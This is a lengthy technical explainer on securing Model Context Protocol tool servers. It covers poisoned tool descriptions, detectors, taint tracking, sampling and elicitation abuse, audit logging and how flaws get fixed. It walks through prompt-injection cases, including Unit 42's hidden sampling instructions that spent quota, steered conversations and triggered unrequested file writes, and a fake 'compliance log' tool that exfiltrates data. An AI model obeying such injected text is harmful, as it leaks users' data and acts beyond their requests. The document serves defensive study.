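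One proposed list of dangerous keywords includes "read" and "password", but almost every legitimate file tool has "read" in its description. Broad lists like this produce so many warnings that users ignore them, while narrower lists miss reworded attacks. Scanning takes little effort and catches careless attackers, but a host shouldn't treat a clean scan as proof of safety.

Pinning deals with the rug pull. When the user approves a tool, the host stores a fingerprint of its full definition and compares it each time the server sends the list:

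```python
def fingerprint(tool):
    text = json.dumps(tool, sort_keys=True)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()

def check(server, tool):
    key = (server, tool["name"])
    if approved.get(key) != fingerprint(tool):
        hold_for_review(server, tool)
```

`json.dumps` writes the definition as text in a fixed order, and SHA-256 turns that text into a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes. The fingerprint has to cover the schema as well as the description, since the attack can be in an added parameter. The key includes the server, so approving a tool doesn't approve one with the same name on another server.

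Pinning reliably detects a changed description, but it doesn't protect against a description that was malicious when the user approved it, or a server that changes its code or results without changing the description. It also requires the user to approve every legitimate update to the description. If the host shows the difference between the old and new text, the user can judge the specific change.

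### Detectors and warnings

A detector is a second model that looks for attacks in what the agent reads or does. Zhang and colleagues added one called MCIP to their ten agents. The average attack rate fell from 40.35% to 28.69%, and the share of tasks the agents completed under attack fell from 56.50% to 48.91%. On their combined measure, GPT-5's loss in completed tasks outweighed its gain in security.

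Yang and colleagues tested two defences, MCIP and Firewalled Agentic Networks. Against poisoned tool descriptions, MCIP stopped the attack in two of 15 runs on OpenAI's platform and in none on the other hosts. Firewalled Agentic Networks stopped none on any host. Both defences worked much better against instructions hidden in tool results. MCIP also raised the cost of a test round from $0.41 to $0.76 on Claude Desktop and from $0.11 to $0.46 on Cursor.

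Detectors that block attacks can also make an agent much less useful. *AutoDojo* reports that the detector PIGuard cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. An attack that adapted to the defence still succeeded 8.2% of the time. Published detection rates are therefore weak evidence of security unless the tests included attackers who knew about the detector.

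Warnings in the model's own instructions are easy to add but achieve little. When Maloyan and Namiot told models never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation, the rate of cross-server attacks fell from 61.3% to 47.2%. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports that a warning reduced the attack success rate over ten attempts only from 99.8% to 99.5%. That experiment used a very small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about current assistants.

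### Training the model

Training accounts for much of the progress reported in the 2026 system cards, and it benefits every host that uses the model. Its effect on usefulness is harder to see. For example, a model that has learned to distrust all text from tools may ignore a server's legitimate message that a refund needs a second step.

Training also gives no guarantee. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. The Opus 5 result of zero in 129 browser scenarios is strong evidence about those scenarios, but it may not apply to an operator who connects an unusual combination of servers. The Opus 4.6 figures for coding and screen control show how much results can differ between settings.

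### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

The host can limit what untrusted text can cause, rather than rely on the model to recognise an attack. One way is to label every piece of data with its origin and keep the label attached as the data moves through the system. If the accountant types an email address, the host marks it as hers, but if the address comes from a supplier's note, the host marks it untrusted and a rule outside the model blocks mail to it. Security engineers call this information flow control, or taint tracking. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a Microsoft system, FIDES, which uses this method to block indirect injection with fixed rules.

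The difficulty comes when the model reads trusted and untrusted text together. Anything it writes afterwards may depend on the supplier's note, so a strict host has to treat all of it as untrusted, and soon the agent can do very little. A stricter design avoids the mixing:

1. A planning model sees the accountant's request and the approved tools, and writes the steps: fetch invoice 4471, extract the due date, add it to her calendar.
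2. A second model with no tools reads the invoice and returns only the due date.
3. Ordinary code checks that the answer is a date and passes it to the calendar tool.

An instruction in the invoice can't add a step to the plan, because the system made the plan before reading the invoice. It can still supply a false date. The design also works poorly for a request such as "deal with this email", where the next step depends on what the email contains.

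Maloyan and Namiot measured the price of limiting the flow of data between servers:

| Rule for data that passes between servers | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Ask the user each time | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Forbid it | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Forbidding flows between servers prevents most of the attacks but also about a third of the useful work. The researchers propose a protocol extension, AttestMCP, which signs messages and checks capabilities, and report that it reduces the overall attack rate from 52.8% to 12.4%. They say it asks the user about these flows by default, yet its reported rate for cross-server attacks is 8.7%, the same as under the outright ban. The 12.4% rate may therefore come with a larger loss of usefulness than the 87.4% they quote for usefulness suggests. The researchers acknowledge that signatures can't protect against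 a false instruction in a genuine document.

Designs that enforce fixed rules have the strongest argument for them, because the rules hold however persuasive the text is. There is less evidence on complete systems. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* proposes policy rules, approval and taint tracking, but its experiment with a real model tests only the warning in the prompt.

### Separating private data, untrusted text and a way out

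An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent reads the attacker's text, has access to private data and can send that data out. An operator can block the theft by removing any one of these conditions, even if the model obeys every injected instruction. All three were present in the GitHub, WhatsApp and Supabase cases.

The accountant could use two assistants. One reads supplier emails and can only produce drafts and summaries. The other has access to the ledger and the payment system and never sees raw text from outside. She copies what she needs from one to the other, which takes time and is less convenient than using a single agent. She can also carry an attack across if she copies text without reading it.

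The channel for sending data out is the hardest of the three to close. Email is an obvious one, but a web search also sends its query to the search company, and a link can contain data in its address. Every call to a remote MCP server sends its arguments to whoever runs that server, so an operator who switches off the email tool but leaves a remote currency converter connected has left a channel open.

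The rule addresses data theft and doesn't prevent other damage. An injected instruction to delete an invoice can work without private data or an outgoing channel, so destructive tools need their own limits.

### Asking the user, and approval fatigue

Many hosts show an approval dialog before a tool runs. In Maloyan and Namiot's measurements, asking users to approve each flow between servers roughly halved the success rate of attacks. But they assumed that users read every dialog carefully, and they note that people may click "Allow" out of habit without looking.

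This is approval fatigue, and agents encourage it by asking for permission so often. If the accountant's assistant asks her for permission 50 times a day, after 100 working days she will have approved 5,000 harmless calls, and clicking will have become automatic. A malicious call among them would look like the rest. No experiment described here measured how often real users catch such a call, so 31.7% is an optimistic figure for a prompted system in daily use.

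The dialogs can hide signs of an attack. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Desktop and Cline, a coding assistant, show all of a call's parameters but require the user to scroll sideways to see long values. An attacker can put stolen data in the part that is off screen. They found that parameters were even harder to see in Cursor, which gave no specific warnings.

A host can ask for approval less often and make each request more useful. It needs a dialog for a payment, a deletion or a message to a new address, but not every time it reads an invoice from a server that the accountant has already approved. The dialog should show the full arguments as the host will send them, because a model under an attacker's influence could write a reassuring summary. It should also show where a value came from.

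Even a careful reader can miss an altered argument. The dialog shows the right supplier and amount and a plausible account number, and few people know a supplier's account number by heart. The host or the invoice server can compare the account number shown with the one on file and interrupt the accountant only when they differ.

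## What are the risks when a server asks the client for a model completion or for user input?

An instruction hidden in a document such as an invoice reaches the model only when a tool returns the document. Two optional MCP features let a server reach the model or the user more directly. Sampling lets a server write a prompt for the user's model, and elicitation lets it ask the user a question through the client. Both have legitimate uses, but a malicious server can use them to reach users through an application they trust.

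### How sampling works

Suppose the accountant's firm connects a server that summarises supplier contracts. The server's developer has no account with a model provider, so the server requests completions from the model that the accountant's assistant already uses. Under revision 2026-07-28, this takes six steps.

1. The client calls the tool `summarise_contract`.
2. The server replies that it needs input. The reply contains a `sampling/createMessage` request with the contract's text and an instruction to summarise it.
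3. The client shows the accountant the request, and she approves, edits or rejects it.
4. The client sends the approved request to a model.
5. The client shows her the model's answer, which she can also edit or reject.
6. The client repeats the original tool call with the answer attached, and the server returns the summary.

Whoever pays for the assistant pays for the model completion in step 4, and the server never holds a key. The reviews in steps 3 and 5 are only recommendations, so a client that skips both still complies. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* advises that a human "should" always be able to deny the request, and the protocol's first revision used the same word.

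The client has more control over the rest of the request:

| Part of the request | What the server supplies | What the client may do |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | The text the model will read | Let the user see and edit it |
| System prompt | A role or general instructions for the model | Change or ignore it without telling the server |
| Model preferences | Priorities for cost, speed and intelligence, and suggested model names | Choose the model itself |
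| `includeContext` | A request to add context from this server or from all connected servers | Change or ignore it |
| `maxTokens` | The maximum length of the answer | Stay within it |
| Tools | Tools the model may propose to use for this request | Decline to support them |

The `includeContext` field could undo the separation between servers. If a currency converter asks for context from all servers and the client agrees, the answer may contain the accountant's invoices. Revision 2025-11-25 discouraged this use, and the July revision formally deprecated it.

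Tools can multiply the cost of sampling. When the model proposes a tool call, the server runs the tool and sends a new sampling request with the result, so one question from the user can lead to a long series of paid completions. The specification recommends that both the server and the client limit the number of rounds.

### Three attacks on one coding assistant

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated three abuses of sampling in an unnamed but widely used coding assistant. The researchers modified a demonstration server from Anthropic to offer a tool that summarised code. The tool worked, but the server added hidden instructions to the prompt it sent through sampling.

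A server can use hidden instructions to consume the user's quota. In one case, a hidden instruction asked the model to write a fictional story after the summary, which added about 1,000 words. The assistant condensed the tool's output before displaying it, so the user saw an ordinary summary, and the story appeared only in the server's console output.

A server that asks the client for a model completion can use the request to steer the rest of the conversation. In one case, the server told the model to include an instruction in its answer. That answer became part of the conversation, and the assistant then replied to later questions in pirate speak.

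A server can prompt the model to make a hidden tool call. In one example, the server told the model to use `writeFile`, and the assistant wrote its answer to a file the user had not requested. The summary mentioned the file, but in a place where few users would notice it.

The quota experiment is the strongest evidence of a danger specific to sampling, because a server cannot make the user's model do separate work for it without that feature. A malicious server could have produced the pirate speak without sampling by putting the instruction in its tool result. In the file experiment, the malicious server itself supplied `writeFile`, and a local server can usually write files without a model's help. The attack would be more serious if the model used another server's file tool, which Unit 42 considers possible but did not demonstrate.

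Unit 42 tested one host and reports no success rates. It also warns that other hosts may show the full answer or filter it differently.

A thousand-word story is roughly 1,300 tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, one story would cost 2.6 cents, but 5,000 such requests in a day would cost $130. If the user has a fixed allowance, these requests might use it up partway through the day, and the assistant would stop working.

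### What the client can limit

The available controls protect against different abuses:

| Control | Spent quota | Steered conversation | Hidden tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the request and let the user edit it | She can delete the extra task | She can delete the instruction | She can delete the instruction |
| Limit requests and tokens per server | Caps the loss | No protection | Only limits the number |
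| Choose a cheaper model | Lowers the cost | No protection | No protection |
| Stop generation after a set time | Ends one very long answer | No protection | No protection |
| Ask before each tool call | No protection | No protection | She can refuse it |

Showing users the request guards against the most risks, but only if they read it. The accountant will not check a 40-page contract for one added sentence. Unit 42 recommends strict templates that separate the user's content from what the server adds, so a host could show her the server's few lines on their own.

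Limits on spending do not depend on her attention. A client can count the tokens that each server requests:

```python
def allow_sampling(server, request):
    wanted = request["maxTokens"]
    if spent[server] + wanted > DAILY_LIMIT:
        return False
    if not user_approves(server, request):
        return False
    spent[server] += wanted
    return True
```

The server sets `maxTokens`, so this field alone doesn't protect the user's budget. The function refuses any request that would take the server over its daily limit. A complete version would also count the text sent to the model, because providers bill for that too.

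The July revision makes such a limit more important because a server may answer each retry with another request. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results* explains that once a developer has registered a handler for these requests, the Ruby library answers them and repeats the call automatically. The developer therefore has to put the approval step and the request counting in that handler.

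The specification recommends rate limits for sampling but does not mention a timeout. A timeout would limit one long generation but not many short ones. The simplest protection is to leave sampling off. A client declares on every request whether it supports sampling, and a server must not send sampling requests to a client that doesn't support it.

### Why the project deprecated sampling

*Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026) proposed the change in April. Van Gent argued that sampling is hard to implement correctly because a client needs approval pages, model selection, security checks and support for tool loops. Few clients had added it since 2024, and a server that needs a model can call a provider directly. Security was more a benefit of the proposal than a motive for it, although Van Gent called sampling the most security-sensitive of the three features.

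Sampling is deprecated but still works. *Deprecated Features*, the Model Context Protocol's registry, lists the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027 as the earliest that could remove it, and the maintainers may wait longer. Software that uses older revisions can keep the feature after its removal.

However, the way a server delivers the request changed immediately. Körbächer (2026) explains in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* that, before July, a server could send a sampling request while the client's original call was still open. According to *Deprecated features*, a page in the Model Context Protocol Python library's documentation, this method now fails on connections that use the 2026-07-28 revision. A server can still put the same request inside a multi round-trip reply, and it reaches the same code in the client. A client that supports old and new revisions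 therefore has to apply its limits to both routes.

### When servers use their own keys

If the contract server calls a model provider with its own key, it can no longer use sampling to consume the accountant's quota or write prompts for her assistant's model. The deprecation moves some of the risk outside the protocol's messages. Van Gent concludes that it introduces no new security concerns, which is true of the messages themselves.

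- **The operator pays.** Anyone who can call the tool can now run up the operator's bill. Where a server accepts anonymous callers, that means anyone on the internet, so the operator needs the limits that the client used to need.
- **Someone has to store the key.** An attacker who takes over the server can steal it. If the server runs on the accountant's laptop, she may have to supply a key of her own, and then a malicious server can spend her money without the host seeing the requests. A separate key with a spending limit at the provider reduces the damage.
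- **Another company may receive the data.** With sampling, the contract went to a model that the user's client had chosen. Now the server's developer chooses the provider, and the client cannot show the accountant what the server sends.

A hidden instruction in a contract works whether the server uses the client's model or its own. If the server uses its own, the instruction can influence that model's summary, which then goes to the accountant's assistant as an ordinary tool result.

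### Confirmations that pass through the client

Servers also use multi round-trip requests for elicitation, which means asking the user for input. Under revision 2026-07-28, a server can do this only in reply to a tool call, a request to read a resource, or a request for a prompt template, so it can't interrupt the user at an arbitrary moment. Model Context Protocol quotes Supabase, a database company, which plans to use the pattern to ask users before a tool creates a project that costs money or runs a query that would delete data.

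Suppose the accountant asks for a €400 payment, and the invoice server asks her to confirm it. The server can put the payment's details in `requestState`, the block of state that the client returns with her answer.

Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) is fairly specific about protecting this state, although Akamai's analysts criticised the lack of a prescribed method. Servers must treat the state as attacker-controlled. If it affects access or the server's decisions, they must protect it, for example with an HMAC (a code computed from the data and a secret key), and reject it if the check fails. The state should also contain the user's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request.

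With those checks, the server rejects a confirmation for €400 if the client attaches it to a payment of €4,000. But the client could still send the €400 confirmation twice before it expires. The server has to record which confirmations it has used, or it may pay the supplier twice.

Even an unaltered confirmation doesn't prove that a user approved the action, because a compromised client, or one set to accept everything, can return "accept" without asking anyone. Elicitation therefore helps against model mistakes when the client reports the user's real answer, but it can't replace permission checks on the server.

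### Elicitation as a route for phishing

Elicitation has two modes. In form mode, the client shows the user a form with the fields the server lists and sends back the answers. In URL mode, the client offers the user a web address, and whatever they enter on that page bypasses the client and the model.

Revision 2025-06-18 of the Model Context Protocol (2025) barred servers from using elicitation to request sensitive information, so a server had no approved way to collect an API key through this feature. Revision 2025-11-25 added URL mode for passwords, keys, tokens and payment details, and still barred servers from requesting them through forms.

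A malicious server can ignore that rule. A currency converter could display a form inside the assistant the accountant uses every day, asking for her ledger password "to confirm the exchange rate". Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* therefore requires the client to make clear which server sent the request and to let her decline, which the June 2025 revision only recommended. The client should take the server's name from her own configuration or from the server's address, because a malicious server can report any name. A filter for fields called "password" would catch only the most obvious attempts.

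In URL mode, the client must show the user the full address, get her consent before opening it, and never fetch the page in advance. The specification also recommends highlighting the domain and warning about Punycode, an encoding for domain names with non-Latin letters, some of which look like Latin ones. These measures still rely on her recognising a false domain. A password manager protects her better because it fills in a password only on the site where she saved it.

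An attacker can also exploit an honest server. Suppose a receipts server connects its users' accounts at an outside storage service:

1. The attacker, who has an account on the receipts server, calls a tool that needs the storage service.
2. The server creates a login link and sends it to the attacker's client.
3. The attacker emails the link to the accountant instead of opening it.
4. She sees the storage service's genuine login page and approves the connection, believing it is her own.
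5. The storage service returns an authorisation code to the receipts server, which exchanges it for a token and stores the token under the attacker's account.
6. The attacker can now open her receipts through the server.

Every address is genuine, and the accountant's client never receives the request, so no rule for clients can help. The server has to check that the person who opens the link is the person who triggered the request. For example, the link can first open a page on the receipts server, where the server checks that the user logged in to the browser is the user who made the tool call.

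Other protocols face the same problems. Agent Client Protocol (2026) added stable versions of both modes on 24 July.

### Does a planted prompt steal a credential?

Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the state handles that replaced sessions offer a new way to impersonate users, because an injected instruction could expose or replace these handles. Kale writes that "a handle planted or read via prompt injection is a valid credential".

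The specification does not treat a handle as a credential. If a server stores state under each verified user's identity, another user cannot use a stolen handle. This also protects against a planted handle, which might otherwise lead the accountant's assistant to save her data in a basket that the attacker created and can open later.

Kale is right about servers that omit this precaution or have no login. The exposure has also grown. Backslash Security, a vendor that makes the same argument, points out that an attacker can find a handle in prompts, tool output or logs. Its comparison overstates the advantage of sessions, though, since a server can cancel a handle just as it could cancel a session.

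*SEP-2567 — Handle Stores*, documentation from the independent toolkit mcpkit, describes explicit handles as design guidance with no official conformance tests, so a server can accept any handle from anyone and still pass every protocol test. Kale proposes validating the handle on every request, which the specification already recommends, so the headline describes a common programming mistake better than it describes the new revision.

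### Interfaces that the server draws

MCP Apps, an official extension, lets a server supply an interactive page that the host displays inside the conversation. The invoice server could show a table with an "Approve" button beside each invoice. The browser isolates the page's code in a sandboxed iframe. According to Model Context Protocol, that code can't read the host's cookies or run scripts in the host's page, and the host decides which host functions the page may use. The Agentic AI Foundation says each action in the page goes through the same consent and audit steps as a direct tool call.

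Kale warns of stored cross-site scripting, a long-known web attack. Suppose a supplier enters a script in an invoice's notes field, and the server's page includes the note as code. When the accountant opens the table, the script runs inside the frame. It could read the other invoices on display or change the account number shown beside a button.

Model Context Protocol (2025) proposed that servers declare their page templates in advance so that hosts can review them. That review can find a malicious template but not a problem in the supplier's note, which arrives later as data. The server's developer has to make the page insert such data as plain text.

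The page must also list the network addresses it uses, as Model Context Protocol's *CSP & CORS* explains, and the browser blocks all others. This makes it harder for the supplier's script to send the invoices to an address of his own. The list does little against a malicious server, which can include its own address.

The sandbox also doesn't stop a page from imitating another one. In form mode, the client draws the form and can label it, but in an MCP App the server controls everything inside the frame, so it can show a convincing copy of the host's login page. A host can reduce this risk by putting the server's name on a border that the page cannot draw over, and by never asking users for their host password inside a conversation.

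## What must logs record, and what can they leak?

If an invoice disappears from the ledger, the accountant's firm has to find out whether she deleted it, her AI assistant deleted it by mistake, or text hidden in a supplier's document caused the deletion. The ledger looks the same in all three cases, so the firm can tell them apart only if the software recorded enough detail at the time.

### Protocol logging and audit records

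MCP's logging feature lets a server send the client messages about its own work, such as a notice that its database connection failed. These messages are a poor source for an audit record, which is the evidence an operator keeps of who did what, because the server controls what it reports and the client may discard the messages.

Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) defines eight severity levels, from "debug" to "emergency". Under revision 2025-11-25, the client set the level with a separate request, `logging/setLevel`. Revision 2026-07-28 removed that request, so the client now names a level in the `_meta` block of each call. According to MCP Ruby SDK's *Logging*, a client receives no log messages for a call without a valid level. A firm that saves these messages could therefore stop receiving them after an upgrade.

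The same revision deprecated the feature, and MCP PHP SDK's *Logging* gives it the same earliest removal date as sampling. Van Gent argued that established logging tools work better and that the feature added work for every client and server. He also saw "minimal security implications" in it. This is fair, because a malicious server would not have reported its own attack.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers recommend that local servers write logs to standard error, an output stream separate from the one that carries MCP messages, and that other servers use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do. According to MCP's Python documentation, nothing in the protocol replaces the old logging feature. A remote server's records stay with its operator unless the operator shares them, so a firm that uses another company's server has to negotiate access to those records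 or keep its own on the client side.

### What an investigator has to reconstruct

The NSA recommends logging every tool and model invocation with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a cryptographic hash of the result. It also recommends logging repeated or malformed requests and authorisation failures. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, adds the prompt that led to the call. It advises keeping logs in the host, client and server, since each has access to a different part of the event.

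| What the record needs | What it settles | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| User and client | Whose token the server accepted, and which application obtained it | Server |
| Tool and its definition | Which tool ran, and which description the model had read | Host |
| Arguments | Which invoice the call concerned | Host and server |
| Approval | Whether a person confirmed the call | Host |
| Result | What the server returned | Host and server |

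For the missing invoice, the combined record of one call might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-06T09:14:22Z",
  "trace_id": "5f0c2a9be1d7438e96a4c3b8d2071f6e",
  "user": "accountant-17",
  "client_id": "https://ledger.example.com/oauth/client.json",
  "client_claims_to_be": "LedgerAssistant 2.1",
  "server": "https://tools.example.com/mcp",
  "tool": "delete_invoice",
  "definition_sha256": "9c1e...",
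  "arguments": { "invoice_id": 4471 },
  "approval": { "decision": "allowed", "by": "accountant-17" },
  "result": { "error": false, "sha256": "e07b..." }
}
```

The record takes the user and client ID from the verified token and keeps the client's unverified name for itself in a separate field. It also includes a fingerprint of the tool definition, which makes it possible to detect a changed description. The NSA describes a malicious server that showed a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use. A log of tool names alone would not show that change.

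The hash of the result lets an investigator check whether a saved copy matches what the server returned, without the log having to store the content. It cannot recover a result that nobody saved. A plain hash also protects short values poorly. A nine-digit customer number has only a billion possibilities, and an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes to find the match. An HMAC prevents this as long as its key stays secret.

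The Coalition for Secure AI suggests using a gateway between clients and servers to collect much of this in one place. The gateway can't log calls to local servers that run over stdio, and if it reads only the `Mcp-Name` header, it can log which tool the client requested but not the arguments, such as which invoice.

### How many servers keep such records?

According to the NSA, "many" MCP implementations omit logging entirely or record only minimal operational metadata. It gives no count, so this is an expert judgement as of May 2026. A count would be hard to obtain. A scanner can detect whether a server requires a login, but it cannot access the server's log files. Source code would show whether a program writes logs, but not whether the operator keeps them.

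One explanation for sparse logs, according to Black Hills Information Security, is that many tools start from Anthropic's example code, which is not ready for production and leaves logging to the developer.

### When the log names the wrong caller

If the invoice server reaches an outside accounting service through one shared account, the service's log shows the same name for every deletion, whichever employee asked for it. With token passthrough, the log may instead fail to identify the invoice server.

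The Coalition for Secure AI recommends token exchange. The invoice server presents the accountant's token to the authorisation server and receives a new one for the accounting service:

```json
{
  "sub": "accountant-17",
  "aud": "https://accounting.example.net",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-server" }
}
```

`sub` identifies the person whose rights apply, and `act` identifies the program acting for her. The accounting service can log both only if it accepts tokens from that authorisation server, which an outside company may refuse to do.

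### A list of calls does not show their cause

A log might show that the assistant read invoice 4470 at 9:13 and deleted invoice 4471 at 9:14. The note in 4470 might have caused the deletion, or the accountant might have asked for both actions. To find out which, the firm needs everything the model had read by 9:14, including the tool descriptions and earlier results. If the host saved only the accountant's typed request, the log won't include the supplier's note.

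With the full input, an investigator can rerun the model with and without the note. If the model proposes the deletion in 14 of 20 runs with the note and in none of 20 without it, the note is the likely cause. This test needs the same version of the model, which the provider may have retired. Asking the model to explain itself is a weak substitute, because it generates a new answer that may not match what caused the call.

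### Linking the records with trace context

The old session identifier helped operators group calls that belonged together. Without it, they need another way to match the host's record with the server's. Revision 2026-07-28 documents a convention for this called trace context, which uses three keys in the `_meta` block. The main one looks like this:

```json
"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-5f0c2a9be1d7438e96a4c3b8d2071f6e-a3c81f5e7d2b9046-01"
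}
```

The value contains a version number, a trace ID for the whole task, the ID of the step that made the call, and a flag that shows whether the caller is recording the trace. The host creates the trace ID when the accountant makes her request. The server stores the ID with its record and passes it to any service it calls. An investigator can then find every step by searching for the ID, if the companies involved share their records.

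Model Context Protocol (MCP) normally expects a prefix on such keys, but it made an exception because existing software already used the plain names, and changing them would have broken the links between records. Agent Client Protocol proposed reserving the same keys so that developers could reuse their tools.

An article on the developer site DZone describes sending this value as a requirement, but the MCP change log only records the convention. Langfuse, which makes monitoring software, notes that clients and servers produce separate traces by default. Some libraries leave developers to connect them. The Ruby library delivers the keys untouched but does not depend on OpenTelemetry, according to MCP Ruby SDK's *Server Context*.

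Trace context helps match records, but it does not prove identity, because the client writes the trace ID and can invent one or copy someone else's. Operators often keep only a fraction of traces to save money. If a firm keeps one trace in ten at random, it has a 90% chance of discarding the trace of any given malicious call. Audit records therefore need to cover every call, even if performance traces are sampled.

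Another of the three keys, `baggage`, carries extra values from one service to the next. A developer who puts the accountant's email address there may send it to every outside server that her assistant calls.

### Secrets and personal data in logs

A server that logs whole requests stores a usable access token with each one. The arguments may also contain bank details or the text of an email. The MCP rules forbid credentials and personal data in log messages, but this ban covers messages sent through the protocol's deprecated logging feature, not the server's own log files.

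According to Merge's documentation, its Agent Handler product, which relays tool calls, removes the user's credential before logging a call and keeps only the session identifier and headers whose names begin with `X-`. Any other secret that a customer puts in an `X-` header would still be logged.

Sensitive data can also leak through tool arguments that clients copy into HTTP headers under the July 2026 revision. If the invoice server marks the field for a customer's tax number with `x-mcp-header`, the request contains a line such as `Mcp-Param-Tax-Id: 123456789`. Encryption hides this line from outsiders on the network, but gateways that decrypt the traffic can read it and may log it. Zavodchik and colleagues warn that a developer could accidentally expose API keys this way. Model Context Protocol guidance advises against marking sensitive arguments and notes that Base64 encoding does not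 keep a value secret.

The `Mcp-Name` header can leak information without any marking. Model Context Protocol requires clients to put a resource's address in this header when they read the resource, such as a file the server offers. A file called `redundancy-plan-meyer.pdf` would therefore reveal its subject in the access log of every gateway that records the header.

### Text in a log can reach a model

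Attackers can write to many logs without breaking in. If the invoice server records rejected requests, a stranger can send it a call for a tool whose name contains an instruction. The server refuses the call but logs the name. If the firm later asks an assistant to summarise failed requests, the instruction becomes part of that assistant's input. The NSA warns more generally that one agent's output can become another's instructions.

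The client's log is exposed too. A client should log a warning when it rejects a tool because of a faulty header marking, and the warning includes the tool's name, which a malicious server chooses.

Writing log entries as JSON prevents an attacker from forging a separate entry with a line break, but a model reading the log may still follow instructions inside an entry. A log-reading assistant should therefore have no tools that change anything or send data out. It could still produce a misleading summary, so a person should check the original entries before closing an incident.

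### Tools that ask the model to keep a log

A malicious server can offer a tool described as a compliance log, with instructions to call it after every task and pass it the user's request and the results. The model may comply because keeping records sounds routine and does not change the answer the user sees. The data then goes to whoever runs the server. Huang and colleagues tested several poisoned tools, including one that tried to record the user's activity.

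The firm's own audit record would show these calls as successful uses of a logging tool. A reviewer would have to notice that the calls' arguments contain material from other servers. The host can avoid this by writing its audit record in ordinary code, without involving the model. It can then treat any outside tool that requests a copy of the conversation as suspicious.

### Full records and privacy

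The NSA's request for exact parameters conflicts with keeping personal data out of logs. A complete log of the accountant's assistant would contain customers' details, private messages and perhaps her questions about sick leave. An attacker could steal all of it from one place, and her employer could see her work in detail.

A firm can keep two kinds of record. The first covers every call and stores only harmless arguments in readable form:

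```python
READABLE = {
    "delete_invoice": {"invoice_id"},
    "send_email": {"template"},
}

def for_log(tool, arguments):
    allowed = READABLE.get(tool, set())
    return {
        name: value if name in allowed else keyed_hash(value)
        for name, value in arguments.items()
    }
```

`keyed_hash` computes an HMAC. The function hides any argument that nobody has listed, so a new tool's arguments are hidden by default. The second record holds the full arguments, results and model input in encrypted storage. Only a few people can open it, and the firm deletes it after a set time.

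If the firm deletes full records after 30 days and discovers the theft on day 45, it can still see which tools ran and on which invoices, but it can no longer read the note that caused the calls. Keeping full records for a year would preserve the note, but also a year of other people's private data. The firm could keep full records longer for payments and deletions than for searches.

### What missing logs do to an incident

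The NSA describes an attack on open-source MCP agents in which unchecked tool parameters let attackers run commands, and it blames the lack of both validation and logging. Logging would not have stopped the first command, but an alert based on the logs might have exposed the attack before the attackers ran many more.

Poor logs also make an intrusion more work to respond to. If a shared invoice server cannot show which customers' records an intruder read, its operator may have to warn all of them and replace every credential. With a record of each call, it could warn only those whose invoices appear there. This works only if the intruder could not edit the log, which is why the Coalition for Secure AI calls for immutable records. A server can send each entry immediately to a separate system that accepts new entries but does not let the server change old ones.

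## How are flaws in tool servers found, reported and fixed?

The accountant's firm can correct the code itself if its logs point to a flaw in its own invoice server. A flaw in a server that someone else wrote takes longer to fix. Whoever finds it reports it privately to the maintainer, the person or company in charge of the code. The maintainer writes a fix, an authorised organisation assigns a CVE number, and each user then has to install the new version.

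### From a report to an installed fix

`mcp-server-git` is Anthropic's reference server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. Developers study reference servers to learn how to build their own. According to Techzine's *Multiple vulnerabilities found in Anthropic's Git MCP server*, the security company Cyata reported three flaws in it to Anthropic in June 2025. One tool could set up a Git project anywhere on the disk, another passed the caller's text to Git unchecked, and a faulty path check let callers reach projects outside the permitted folder. Anthropic released fixes on 17 December and removed the tool that set up projects.

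Six months is a long time for a company with Anthropic's resources. By contrast, SD Times' *JFrog finds MCP-related vulnerability, highlighting need for stronger focus on security* reports that the main maintainer of `mcp-remote` fixed its login flaw quickly. A project that relies on one person can respond faster than a company if that person is available.

The fix protects only people who install version 2025.12.17 or later. Techzine reports that servers closely modelled on Anthropic's example have the same flaws. The CVE numbers were assigned to Anthropic's server, so an operator who runs a copy under another name may never see a warning.

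Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, followed 53 known flaws in 45 MCP servers. Maintainers took 37.3 days on average to fix a flaw, and a typical fix changed about 204 lines. Four of the 41 fixes the team examined left the flaw exploitable. In nine cases the maintainer replied but did not fix the flaw, and in three nobody replied. The team counted from the first public report, so this average leaves out waits before publication, like Cyata's. The unfixed flaws had been public for 92.3 days on average when data collection ended, so their final exposure will be longer.

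Some fixes also require users to change a setting. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to databases, added an option in version 0.25.0 to limit which host names may reach the server. This protects against DNS rebinding, but Averlon's *CVE-2026-11624* reports that the default value was `*`, which permits every host. Users who updated without changing it were still exposed, though the server displayed a warning at startup. GitLab's *CVE-2026-9739* (2026) describes a related mistake in the same product, in which Google added checks on the calling website but accidentally left in a header that let any website read the response.

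Shi and colleagues propose protecting unpatched servers by adding warnings to their tool descriptions and asking the model to reconsider each call. On GPT-4o, this cut successful attacks from 56.61% of attempts to 0.04%. A warning about the wrong kind of flaw still reduced the rate to 9.89%, so much of the effect may come from making the model more cautious in general. The method can help while a user waits for a fix, but it doesn't stop attackers who send requests by hand, because those requests bypass the model.

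### Small, abandoned and unapproved servers

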